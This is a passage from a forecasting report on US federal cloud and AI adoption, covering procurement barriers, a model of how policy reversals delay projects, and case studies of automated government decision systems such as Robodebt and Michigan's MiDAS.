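### Budgets fixed years ahead

Agencies have to describe their technology in detail long before they can buy it. Kundra complained that agencies needed detailed budgets several years in advance, and that the technology could change fundamentally between when an agency wrote its requirements and when a contractor started delivering. OMB's reviews had found projects that would produce nothing usable for the first six years.

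Congress created a central Technology Modernization Fund in December 2017, seven years after the mandate. Its first cloud awards give some idea of what migration costs when the money is available. According to GAO, the fund had awarded about $61 million to four projects by March 2019:

| Agency | Award | Work | Planned time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA | $20.65 million | New payroll and leave system | Within 2 years |
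| Housing and Urban Development | $20 million | Five critical business systems | Within 2 years |
| Energy | $15.2 million | 45 separate email systems | Within 3 years |
| Agriculture | $5 million | Ten applications | Not given |

Housing's award comes to $4 million per critical system, and Energy's to about $340,000 per email system. These are minimum costs, since some awards were meant to speed up work already under way. The awards also suggest that funded migrations take two or three years even when they stay on schedule. Budget preparation starts eighteen months before the fiscal year, which adds 50 to 75 percent to that time.

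Moving to the cloud then creates a different budget problem, because providers charge by use. In the 2026 audit, 17 of 24 agencies reported trouble controlling cloud costs. Commerce officials told GAO that they could not predict a system's cloud usage from its usage on their own machines, so costs were uncertain for the first few years. They also said the agency might not have the money to cover an overrun. Energy officials complained about charges for moving data in and out.

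GSA officials estimated that agencies would spend about $7 billion on rented computing infrastructure between 2023 and 2028. They estimated that agencies could save more than $2.35 billion, about a third, through better cost management and the long-term discounts that commercial customers use. Complicated buying rules were among the obstacles they named. The estimate assumes that agencies widely adopt practices GSA promotes, but pilots also showed savings, with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reporting about 40% a year.

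### Rules written for other purchases

Fifteen of the 24 agencies said outdated buying rules had hindered them. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchases, treats what an agency buys as either a product or a service, and metered computing fits neither category well. Its definition of information technology dates from 1996 and was last revised in 2004. Officials rewrote all 53 parts of the regulation in 2025 but did not add a definition of cloud computing.

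Contracting staff have found ways around this, but they require more paperwork. Defense officials told GAO that work under one Air Force cloud contract needed more than 400 separate line items. The Agency for International Development had to collect price proposals for different levels of use to fit a variable bill into a fixed-price contract. In January 2019, an advisory panel recommended a new category for pay-by-use purchases. Congress let Defense try it in 2021, and other agencies were still asking for something similar when GAO interviewed them.

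Even so, the rules did not cause the multi-year delays, though they add cost to each purchase. Federal cloud spending rose severalfold under the same rules, and the only time saving an agency measured was small. Education officials said that help from a procurement laboratory at Homeland Security had cut 15 days from the time needed to choose a supplier.

### Too few staff, and fear of disruption

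Kundra described a general shortage of people qualified to manage technology programmes. The CIO Council's *From Cloud First to Cloud Smart* set out the strategy that replaced Cloud First in 2019. The strategy named the workforce as one of three pillars of cloud adoption, alongside security and procurement. In 2026, ten of 24 agencies still said that limited resources kept them from getting the cloud staff they needed.

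None of these sources separately estimates the delay caused by the staff shortage, and the figures for security approval already include much of it. Homeland Security, for example, lacked the staff to carry out the assessments that approval required. One provider traced delays to turnover among the officials who sign approvals, because each new official had to learn the case. Adding a separate staffing delay to the approval delay would count some months twice.

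There is less evidence on fear of disruption. Labor officials said that not all old applications should or could go to the cloud. That may be a sound engineering judgment or an excuse to put off unpleasant work. The White House's technology council seems to have had the same doubt in 2017, when it recommended that OMB ask agencies which systems they had not moved because of "perceived or encountered difficulties".

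Keeping a system in a traditional data centre has risks too. Kundra's example was the 2009 "Cash for Clunkers" scheme, which paid people to trade in old cars. Its system was built for 250,000 transactions but eventually processed about 690,000. Demand overwhelmed it within three days, and it took over a month to become stable.

### What agencies used without approval

OMB made FedRAMP compulsory, but many agencies used cloud services that lacked FedRAMP approval. In GAO's December 2019 audit, 15 of 24 agencies reported using a total of 247 unapproved services. One agency used 90 of them, and the other fourteen averaged about 11 each. Of 47 providers that GAO surveyed, 31 said that agencies had used their unapproved services in fiscal year 2017, about three years after the compliance deadline. Agencies held 926 approvals in July 2019, so they reported roughly one unapproved service for every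 four approvals.

Nine agencies told OMB that they were using unapproved services in the last three months of 2022. One of them was GSA, which runs FedRAMP. The real number was probably higher. Veterans Affairs and Treasury were not among the nine, but both told GAO that they had used unapproved services, perhaps earlier. Defense reported separately because its data are classified.

Officials said that some services met a need particular to one agency and that others were already in use before FedRAMP existed. Enforcement was also weak. OMB and GSA did not set up a process for checking each agency's compliance until September 2023, almost twelve years after OMB's order, and had not fully implemented it when GAO reported in January 2024.

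Official dates can therefore be earlier or later than actual use. An office may start using a service years before it is approved if the service is cheap to buy and can be used at once. For a large sensitive system, the standard or the contract comes first and real work follows, as it did at the intelligence agencies. A forecaster who wants the date of first routine use should look for evidence of the work itself, such as bills, user numbers or audit findings, and treat an approval as one clue among several. The same caution applies to the start dates that agencies enter in their AI use case inventories.

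### Which barriers would slow any technology

Security approval, early budgets and the shortage of skilled staff would slow almost anything an agency buys from an outside provider and runs over a network. A forecast for AI should include them at roughly the strength they had for the cloud, unless specific evidence shows they have weakened. It should also include the buying rules where a supplier charges by use, because metered AI services raise the same contracting problem.

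Moving existing data and systems also slowed agencies. They had to work out which old systems could move, re-engineer some of them and pay to transfer the data. Software licences could also restrict where a program ran, a problem GAO has examined separately. An agency that adds an AI tool to a service it already rents avoids most of these barriers, unless the tool has to read case files still on an old machine.

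Fear of disruption belongs partly to each group. Officials moving a payment system worry about an outage, which everyone notices within hours. An AI system used in consequential decisions may run without interruption but deny the wrong people, and the agency may not find out until enough of them appeal. The cloud record doesn't show how long worry about such errors delays adoption.

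## How often government technology policy changed course

Slow approvals, budgets set early and thin staffing delay agencies even when the policy stays the same. Agencies sometimes also have to stop or redo work because the government replaces the policy, closes an approval route or drops a supplier. Since the cloud mandate of December 2010, seven such reversals have been large enough for outsiders to date. The count excludes decision systems that governments withdrew because they had harmed people.

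### Cloud: a strategy, a contract and an approval route

In 2019 the first Trump administration replaced the original policy, Cloud First, with Cloud Smart, which no longer made the cloud the default choice. Suzette Kent, who wrote the new strategy as federal chief information officer, gave the reasons in Federal News Network's *From first to smart, how the cloud now underpins every federal mission*. Many agencies had moved badly designed applications to the cloud without fixing them, and for some systems security or cost made the cloud the wrong choice. Agencies now had to ask whether an application was worth keeping before they moved it.

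There is no sign that this change slowed adoption. CSIS's estimates of federal cloud spending rose from $12 billion in 2022 to about $17 billion in 2024, although nobody knows what agencies would have spent if Cloud First had continued.

The Defense Department lost time on its Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure contract (JEDI), which would have given the whole department one commercial cloud for classified and unclassified work. According to CSIS's *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI*, the department asked for bids in July 2018, chose Microsoft in 2019 and ended the $10 billion project on 6 July 2021 after a series of legal challenges. The department said that its needs and the industry had changed. PilieroMazza, a law firm, noted that the cancellation came only two months after a federal court refused to dismiss Amazon's protest against the award. Changing needs and litigation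 are both plausible explanations, since a contract that spends most of two years in litigation is likely to fall behind the market.

The department still wanted a shared cloud after cancelling JEDI. Its announcement, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *DoD cancels JEDI Cloud contract*, listed unmet needs for commercial cloud services at all three classification levels. The department named a successor the same day and signed the new contracts in 2022, about three years after it had first chosen a supplier. The three-year delay somewhat overstates the loss, because parts of the department were already using commercial services for secret work.

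The third cloud reversal was smaller. In May 2024 the FedRAMP office closed the joint board route, which had let providers win approval without a sponsoring agency. OMB ordered new routes that July, but none was ready. According to a letter to GSA from the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability (2024), the office wrote on 12 August that it would work with a limited number of the providers left without a route. On 12 September it emailed at least one of them that agency sponsorship was still the only way to get approved. GSA had earlier promised the committee in writing that it aimed to honour commitments to providers already in the queue.

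Nancy Mace, the Republican subcommittee chair who signed the letter, had a political interest in criticising a Democratic administration, but the dates alone show the contradiction. According to the letter, the providers had waited nearly a year for clear guidance. Faster reviews began in 2025, so a delay of about one year is a fair estimate for those providers, though services that already had a sponsor lost little.

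### AI: an executive order and its rules

In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In April OMB replaced the rules it had issued under that order about a year earlier. Brookings found that the new memos kept many of the old structures, including chief AI officers and the use case inventories. Of the previously labelled uses that Brookings could match across the 2024 and 2025 inventories, 85% kept their high-impact designation. An office that paused its AI work from January until the new rules came out would have lost about ten weeks, and the reported number of AI uses still grew strongly in 2025.

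The revocation may have done more harm to staffing. The 2023 order had started a hiring drive that officials expected to bring in about 250 people by the summer of 2024 and 500 more over the following year. Agencies posted 318 technical job listings that mentioned AI skills in 2024. Between the start of 2025 and a Brookings report in April 2026, they posted only 160 for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise. The government was also making general cuts to its workforce in those months, so it isn't possible to say how much of the decline came from the policy change.

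### The break with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was a favoured supplier in 2025. The Defense Department awarded it a $200 million contract in July. In August GSA added Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated prices. GSA (2025) also announced that month that agencies in all three branches could each have Claude for up to a year for $1.

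Talks over military use then broke down. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Anthropic insisted on contract terms restricting uses tied to mass surveillance of US citizens or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Defense Department wanted to use the software for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February 2026 Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. GSA removed it from the catalogue and from USAi, a platform where agencies test AI models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security.

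Claude was already in use well beyond the military. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, with nearly 10,000 staff, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which had used Claude to help plan a drive on Mars. According to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026), agencies had six months to phase out Claude, and Treasury, State and Health and Human Services said they would comply. Health and Human Services staff could still use ChatGPT and Gemini.

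For civilian agencies, the ban lasted about a month. A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, paused it on 26 March, and GSA withdrew its announcement and restored Anthropic's products. In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin called the government's broad measures "illegal and baseless" but accepted that the Defense Department could choose its own AI supplier (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). By then the Federal Communications Commission had ordered Claude in May and July (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026). On 27 October GSA expanded its agreement with the company, replacing the nominal price with a 40% discount on metered use (FedScoop, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026).

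The Defense Department did not return to its earlier position. It had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Lin's ruling struck down only one designation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The vote was 2–1, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The department's position could therefore change again.

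Replacing Claude took the department a little over seven months. The six-month period ended in late August. On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's research and engineering chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved. *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report in Prensa Libre, said in early October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Michael, who was defending the decision, also said that users of Maven, the military's intelligence-analysis system, preferred the newer ChatGPT. There is no indication that Maven's users went without a model in the meantime.

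Seven months is much shorter than the three years lost over JEDI, mainly because other companies already sold comparable models. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, and the department now buys from several suppliers. Replacing the model in a Level 3 system would be harder, because a new model may reach different conclusions on the same file. The agency would have to test the system again before using its output as the main basis for a decision.

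### Two models withdrawn for nineteen days

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government, citing national security, ordered the company to cut off access for foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

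The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same software flaws, but it built a new filter that blocked the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some US organisations had already got Mythos 5 back after an approval on 26 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the new filter flags harmless coding requests more often and passes blocked requests to an older model. An agency that had tested the original Fable 5 could therefore need to test it again after even a short withdrawal.

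Parts of the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, also lost access to Mythos 5, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 23 June in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*. In the same period, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, Sobhan (2026) noted in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The count excludes that request because it delayed a release and took nothing away from existing users.

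### Goals, rules and suppliers

A reversal can change a government's goal of adopting more of a technology, its rules for adopting it, or its supplier or contract. The delays below are estimates, in years, for the users most affected.

| Reversal | Date | Kind | What it undid | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Smart replaces Cloud First | 2019 | Rules | Cloud as the default choice | None found |
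| Defense cancels JEDI | July 2021 | Contract | $10 billion award to Microsoft | 3 |
| FedRAMP closes its joint board route | May 2024 | Rules | Approval without a sponsor | 1 |
| Trump revokes the 2023 order | January 2025 | Rules | Risk, reporting and hiring requirements | 0.2 |
| OMB replaces its 2024 AI rules | April 2025 | Rules | Broader definition of covered uses | None found |
| Government breaks with Anthropic | February 2026 | Supplier | Claude in federal agencies | 0.6 in Defense, 0.1 elsewhere |
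| Government restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Supplier | Access to two new models | 0.05 |

Four reversals concerned rules, three concerned suppliers or contracts, and none abandoned the goal of adopting the technology. Cloud Smart comes closest to an exception, since its guidance was that some systems should stay where they were, but it still promoted the cloud, and spending kept growing. Brookings describes three consecutive administrations that made AI adoption a priority. Even the order against Anthropic required the use of other companies' models.

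A change of president tests a policy goal more than an ordinary year does. The cloud goal lasted through the handovers of 2017, 2021 and 2025, and the AI goal, which dates from an executive order in 2020, lasted through the last two. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, adds one imaginary reversal and one imaginary survival to the record. With five survivals, the chance of a reversal at the next handover is one in seven. If the handovers that both goals survived are counted only once, there are three survivals and the chance is one in five. Both figures are probably too high, since politicians of both parties have backed both goals, but they are a reason not to set the chance at zero.

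The goal that survived, to adopt more AI, is also weak. Agencies can meet it and still stop at Level 2, and no administration has set a target for decisions that rest mainly on AI. Even after several years of a stable goal, agencies spent only about 3% of their IT money on the cloud. The stability gives a forecaster some confidence that agencies will resume work after an interruption rather than abandon it.

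### From a list to a rate

Suppose a project would take T years if nobody changed course. Let h be the average number of reversals a year and d the average delay, in years, that each one causes. The project will meet h × T reversals on average, and they will add h × T × d years, so

time needed = T × (1 + h × d).

The cloud record has three reversals in the sixteen years since December 2010, so the yearly reversal rate, h, is 3/16, or 0.19. The reversals caused four years of delay in total, so the average delay, d, is 1.33 years. Rounding up to 0.2 reversals a year and 1.5 years of delay per reversal gives a multiplier of 1.3, so a project that needed six years would take 7.8. Rounding up is reasonable because the list leaves out contracts that agencies cancelled without much publicity.

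| Record used | h | d | Multiplier | Six years becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud, since December 2010 | 0.19 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 7.5 |
| Cloud, rounded up | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 7.8 |
| AI, since 2020 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 1.14 | 6.9 |
| AI, since January 2025 | 2 | 0.21 | 1.43 | 8.6 |
| Both fields together | 0.32 | 0.69 | 1.22 | 7.3 |

AI reversals have been more than three times as frequent as cloud reversals but about a sixth as long. The rate in the row that starts in January 2025 is too high because the count begins at the first reversal and leaves out the years before it.

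The multiplier does not depend on how policy changes are grouped into events, because h × d equals the total delay divided by the years observed. Counting the ban on Claude and its restoration as two events, or merging the two changes to AI rules into one, changes h and d but not the multiplier. JEDI accounts for about three-fifths of the total delay.

JEDI affected only the Defense Department, so the average is a poor guide to any one agency. A civilian agency would have faced the FedRAMP closure, the changes to AI rules and the short interruptions of 2026. Together these imply a multiplier of about 1.06 in each field, which extends six years to roughly 6.4. A multiplier of 1.3 suits a project that depends on one large contract, but 1.1 is closer to the record for a tool that an agency could buy from several suppliers.

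### How fragile the rate is

Three reversals in sixteen years are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If reversals arrive independently at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.55 a year. If each reversal causes a delay of 1.5 years, a six-year timeline would stretch to between 6.4 and 10.9 years. The delay estimate is no more certain. Without JEDI, the average delay for cloud falls from 1.33 years to half a year, and the multiplier falls from 1.25 to 1.06.

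The assumption of a steady rate is doubtful. All four AI reversals came in the two years after January 2025, two of them within three months of a change of president, and two involved the same company. A forecast that runs past January 2029, when the next president takes office, should include new AI rules around then, regardless of the average rate.

Even with the right rate, the formula gives only an average. At 0.2 reversals a year, a six-year project has about a 30% chance of meeting none and finishing on time, a 36% chance of meeting one and a 34% chance of meeting two or more. The formula also leaves out reversals that arrive while the project is still recovering from an earlier one. Including them raises the average time to T / (1 − h × d), which is 8.6 years for this project instead of 7.8.

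In the other direction, the formula treats each delay as a complete stop, although work often continued. For example, the Defense Department moved off Claude in stages, and FedRAMP providers could still look for a sponsor.

The multiplier should be applied to estimates built up from separate steps, such as eighteen months of budgeting followed by two or three years of migration, because these do not yet allow for a change of course. It should not be applied to the cloud growth rates, such as the 0.25 a year in log-odds. Those rates come from spending between 2012 and 2024, when JEDI collapsed and FedRAMP closed an authorization route, so they already include any slowdown those reversals caused.

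## Governments that have already automated official decisions

Older decision software provides a base rate for governments letting software influence or make decisions, a step the record of cloud adoption doesn't cover. Governments in several countries have automated decisions about welfare debts, fraud, exam grades and disability claims, mostly with programs far simpler than today's AI. Australia and England used fixed formulas, which OMB would not count as AI. The agencies still needed data, legal authority and some public acceptance, as does an agency installing a language model.

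### Five systems and what they did

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. The Department of Human Services proposed it, the government put it in the 2015 budget, and a pilot began that year, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held yearly totals, so the software divided the yearly total by 26, a method called income averaging. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and honestly claimed benefits for the other six, the software would credit them with A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work. It could then calculate a debt that didn't exist, and the person would have to disprove it.

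Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 such mismatches a year. From September 2016 the department sent about 20,000 letters a week. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, opened an inquiry in January 2017. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. Mortgage Business, an Australian trade site, reported that the unlawful debts totalled A$1.73 billion and affected more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, or about A$2,000 each.

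From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past files to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed high-scoring files by hand but were not told why the scores were high. As the authority applied the law, a parent who made a small mistake could have to repay a whole year's benefit. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of about 230 families. A parliamentary inquiry followed in 2020, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents had been wronged, and the count later grew. The model did not select all of them, because the authority also pursued families through separate fraud teams.

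Michigan began replacing its unemployment insurance system around 2011 and switched on the new one, MiDAS, in October 2013. When a claimant's records didn't match an employer's, MiDAS sent a questionnaire. If no answer arrived in time, the software could make a finding of fraud by itself, and the claimant owed the money plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. The state later reviewed 22,427 findings that the software had made alone and concluded that 93% were wrong. Among 31,206 findings that involved staff, 44% were wrong.

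Those two error rates are the closest these cases come to comparing Levels 3 and 4. They suggest that human involvement removed about half the errors, although staff may have handled different kinds of cases. They also show that a sign-off can do little to protect people when the official's evidence comes from the same faulty process.

England used a formula to award school-leaving grades in 2020, after the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic. Teachers ranked their pupils, and a statistical model fitted the ranking to the school's past results. A strong pupil could therefore lose a grade because earlier pupils at the school had done poorly. Small classes largely kept their teachers' grades, which helped private schools. When results came out on 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades were below the teachers' assessments. Scotland had abandoned a similar method two days earlier,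 and England abandoned its own on 17 August.

Of the five systems, only the US Social Security Administration's survived. Its quick disability determination process uses a predictive model to pick out new claims that are very likely to succeed and whose medical evidence is easy to obtain. Those claims go to the front of the queue, and an examiner still decides them. The agency approved the process in March 2006, tried it in its Boston region that August and extended it nationwide by early 2008. By about 2012, this process and a related fast track for severe diagnoses covered roughly 6% of new claims, well over 100,000 a year.

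| System | Approved | Full use | First serious challenge | End | People affected | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | May 2015 | September 2016 | January 2017 | November 2019 | More than 400,000 | 4 |
| Childcare benefit risk scores, Netherlands | 2013 | 2013 or 2014 | August 2017 | About 2020 | At least 26,000 parents in the wider affair | 2 |
| MiDAS fraud findings, Michigan | About 2011 | October 2013 | April 2015 (lawsuit) | August 2015 | About 35,000 wrongly accused | 3 and 4 |
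| Exam grades, England | March 2020 | 13 August 2020 | August 2020 | 17 August 2020 | About 280,000 A-level grades lowered | 4 |
| Quick disability determinations, US | March 2006 | Early 2008 | None that halted it | Still in use | Over 100,000 claims a year | 2 |

The end date for Michigan applies only to fraud findings that the software made alone. The state kept MiDAS for its other work.

### Sixteen months to full use

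From approval to full use, England took about five months, the Netherlands probably less than a year, Australia 16 months, and Social Security and Michigan about two years each. The median is 16 months and doesn't depend on the exact Dutch or Michigan dates, which are the least certain in the table.

Cloud projects took much longer than decision systems. Funded migrations alone took two or three years, and the cloud's share of federal IT spending was still below a fifth more than thirteen years after the mandate. The comparison is partly unfair because a decision system serves one function in one agency, while the cloud figure averages thousands of systems. Decision systems are still the closer match for forecasting a single function.

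These systems spread quickly because one agency controlled the rules, the data and the payments. Once Australia's welfare department decided to average incomes by computer, no other agency had to adopt the method, and each extra case cost almost nothing. A logistic curve fits this kind of adoption poorly, because the share of cases handled by software can stay at zero for years and then approach 100% in one or two. When a function is centrally run, most of the uncertainty is about when the software will be approved, and it may take only a short time to go from first routine use to use in half of all cases.

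Some of the speed came from skipping steps. Before Robodebt began, government lawyers advised that averaging would need a change in the law, but the government went ahead without one. England's formula had to be ready within one school year. An agency that tests its system properly and obtains clear legal authority will probably take longer than the median. Social Security's careful regional rollout took nearly two years. For a system that a government hopes to keep, two years is a safer starting estimate than 16 months.

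Governments withdrew four of the five systems between four days and more than six years after full use began, with a median of about two and a half years. Including the fifth, Social Security's model, which has lasted nearly 19 years so far, raises the median to a little over three years.

The differences depended mostly on how soon the people affected could see that they shared a problem. England's pupils received their grades on the same morning and compared them. Dutch parents received separate demands over several years, and many believed they were the only ones. An AI system that makes scattered errors, each with its own plausible explanation, would resemble the Dutch case, so a forecaster shouldn't take two years without a public outcry as proof that a system works.

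Errors by the model that survived also do less harm. If Social Security's model misses a strong claim, the claim waits in the ordinary queue, whereas the four withdrawn systems took away money, benefits or grades that people expected to have. Canada's immigration department has followed the safer pattern since 2018, when it began using machine learning to sort visitor visa applications from China and India. It extended the method to all visitor visa applications from abroad in 2022. The system can find routine applicants eligible, but an officer checks for security, criminal and health concerns, and only an officer can refuse an application. Automating approvals first gives an agency most of the savings with much less risk of a scandal, so Levels 3 and 4 will probably arrive earlier for favourable decisions than for denials.

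### How often governments withdraw such systems

Four withdrawals out of five is a misleading base rate, mostly because of how people choose examples. Royal commissions investigate disasters, not scoring tools that work without trouble.

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), from the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University, is the widest count of failures. It covers systems that governments had paused or cancelled. The researchers first listed such systems and then did detailed case studies in fraud detection, policing and child welfare, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's entry on the report. The final list had 61 examples from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe, according to Carnegie UK (2022), the charity that supported the work. It included software meant to help officials decide as well as software meant to replace them, so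 it spans several levels of AI role.

A forecaster can use the study to learn why governments give up on these systems, but not how often, because it doesn't count the systems that stayed in use. Its total of 61 could be too high, because it includes pauses, some of which may have been temporary, or too low, because it misses any system that an agency dropped without telling anyone. Redden and Grant had earlier reported more than 50 in *Learning from cancelled systems*, so the list grew as the work went on.

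A rough correction is possible. Among the five systems above, the odds of withdrawal are 4 to 1. If a failed system is k times as likely as a successful one to become well documented, dividing by k gives the true odds:

true odds of withdrawal = 4 / k.

| How much likelier a failure is to be documented (k) | True odds | Chance of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 44% |
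| 10 | 0.4 | 29% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 17% |

Nobody has measured k, but a value below 5 is hard to believe because scandals get far more coverage than software that works. As a loose check, the 61 systems counted would be a quarter of a total of 244 or a tenth of 610. Canada's federal government alone listed more than 400 AI systems in its first public register, published in late 2025. Most of those do not decide cases and many began after 2022, but the register makes it quite plausible that the countries in the study had several hundred decision systems in total.

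Both methods are consistent with a chance of about 20%, with a range of 10% to 40%, that a government withdraws a decision system within several years of full use. The upper end suits Level 3 and 4 systems that deny or penalise people, and the lower end suits tools that only speed up approvals. Withdrawal is a separate risk from the changes of policy or supplier that interrupted federal cloud and AI projects, and it can do more lasting damage. An agency whose system has wrongly accused thousands of people may stop automating that function for years.

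The 16-month median is probably too short for automated decision systems in general, which is another reason to start from two years. Systems that reach everyone quickly do more damage before anyone stops them, so they are more likely to become famous and be among the five cases. Slower projects, and proposals that no minister approved, are missing.

### Rules in Canada and the European Union

Canada has the most developed rules for software used in decisions about individuals. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and became binding on new federal systems a year later. Unlike the US memos, it covers software that follows fixed rules, so it would apply to a Canadian system like Robodebt.

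Before a Canadian government department puts a system into use, it answers a questionnaire called an algorithmic impact assessment and publishes the result. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four bands according to how much harm it could do: little, moderate, high or very high. The software may decide alone in the lower two bands, which is Level 4 in this report's terms, but a person must make the final decision in the upper two, which limits those systems to Level 3.

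A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards can reduce its score by 15%. The high band starts above 50% of the maximum score, so a system with a raw score of 56% would drop from high to moderate and would no longer require a person to make the final decision. The safeguards may well justify this, but the department answers the scoring questions itself.

The assessments are useful to forecasters because departments must publish them before launch, whereas an inventory of existing uses only lists systems an agency already has. But departments had published only a few dozen assessments by the time the register listed more than 400 systems. Although many of the others didn't need one, the gap is too large to assume that every decision system has an assessment.

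The European Union has a broader law, the AI Act, but the parts most relevant here, its main duties for high-risk systems, do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the original date as 2 August 2026 and includes migration and access to essential services among the listed fields. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities.

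Public bodies that already use a system get even longer to comply. A benefits office that installs a scoring tool in November 2027 will have until 2 August 2030, unless it significantly changes the tool's design before then. The office therefore has a reason to buy before December 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterward. The 16-month postponement delays a safeguard without delaying the technology, and it could slightly speed up adoption between now and the end of 2027.

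Older European law already limits Level 4. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation has barred decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions that include decisions authorised by national law with suitable safeguards. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score could itself be such a decision if a lender relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office whose staff nearly always follow a risk score. European governments can still automate these decisions by passing a law, so the rule adds a legislative step but doesn't prevent Level 4.

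### The United Arab Emirates' target

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most ambitious official target. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that 50% of government sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps without a person directing each one. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making", which is Level 4. The government will assess ministers on how fast they make the change.

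Within weeks, at a retreat in May, the government launched its first four agents, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes agents much more modest than the target. The procurement agent "supports procurement teams", and the customer service agent helps staff find information. The tax agent is meant to improve data checks and reviews, which could be Level 1 or Level 2. As described, none of the four makes decisions that bind members of the public.

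Later steps were mostly preparation. The Dubai Media Office reported that the cabinet approved a list of services for the first phase and a plan to train 80,000 federal employees. Ministries began a three-month phase to identify and launch AI functions, according to *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). On 25 November the cabinet approved a full strategy and FedAI, a shared platform for government bodies, and two days later, after seven of the 24 months had passed, the government named 17 partners for it (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*).

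Mira, the UAE's AI assistant for government services, is due to become available in March 2027 (Saseendran, 2026, *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*). On 30 November, officials were still holding workshops to prepare government bodies (Emirates 24|7, 2026, *UAE’s AI-powered government assistant ‘Mira’*).

Whether the UAE meets its target will depend heavily on what it counts. Federal bodies offered 1,633 digital services in the past year, according to the Dubai Media Office. To convert half of them, about 817, by April 2028, the government would need to convert about 50 a month from now on. If it counted transactions instead, of which there were more than 308 million, converting a few heavily used services might be enough. The terms "sectors" and "operations" are even less precise. The November announcement repeated the words "within two years",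 so it isn't clear whether the deadline is still April 2028.

The government seems likely to announce success on time, probably by counting the services that have an AI agent somewhere in the process. That count would be good evidence of widespread Level 1 and Level 2 use, but weak evidence about decisions that no person reviews, unless the government also published how many applications its agents approved or refused alone.

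### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a computer-generated figure, as the minister responsible for public procurement. Semini (2025) reported on Diella's speech to lawmakers in *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, Rama promised that Diella would make procurement "100 percent free of corruption". If software awarded public contracts without review, it would be Level 4 in an area where a single decision can be worth millions of euros.

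Diella began as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. There is no clear public evidence that it has decided a tender. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government has given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert quoted by DW, argued that the constitution requires a minister to be a physical person who can answer to citizens. The actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the government used for Diella, sued for €1 million in damages.

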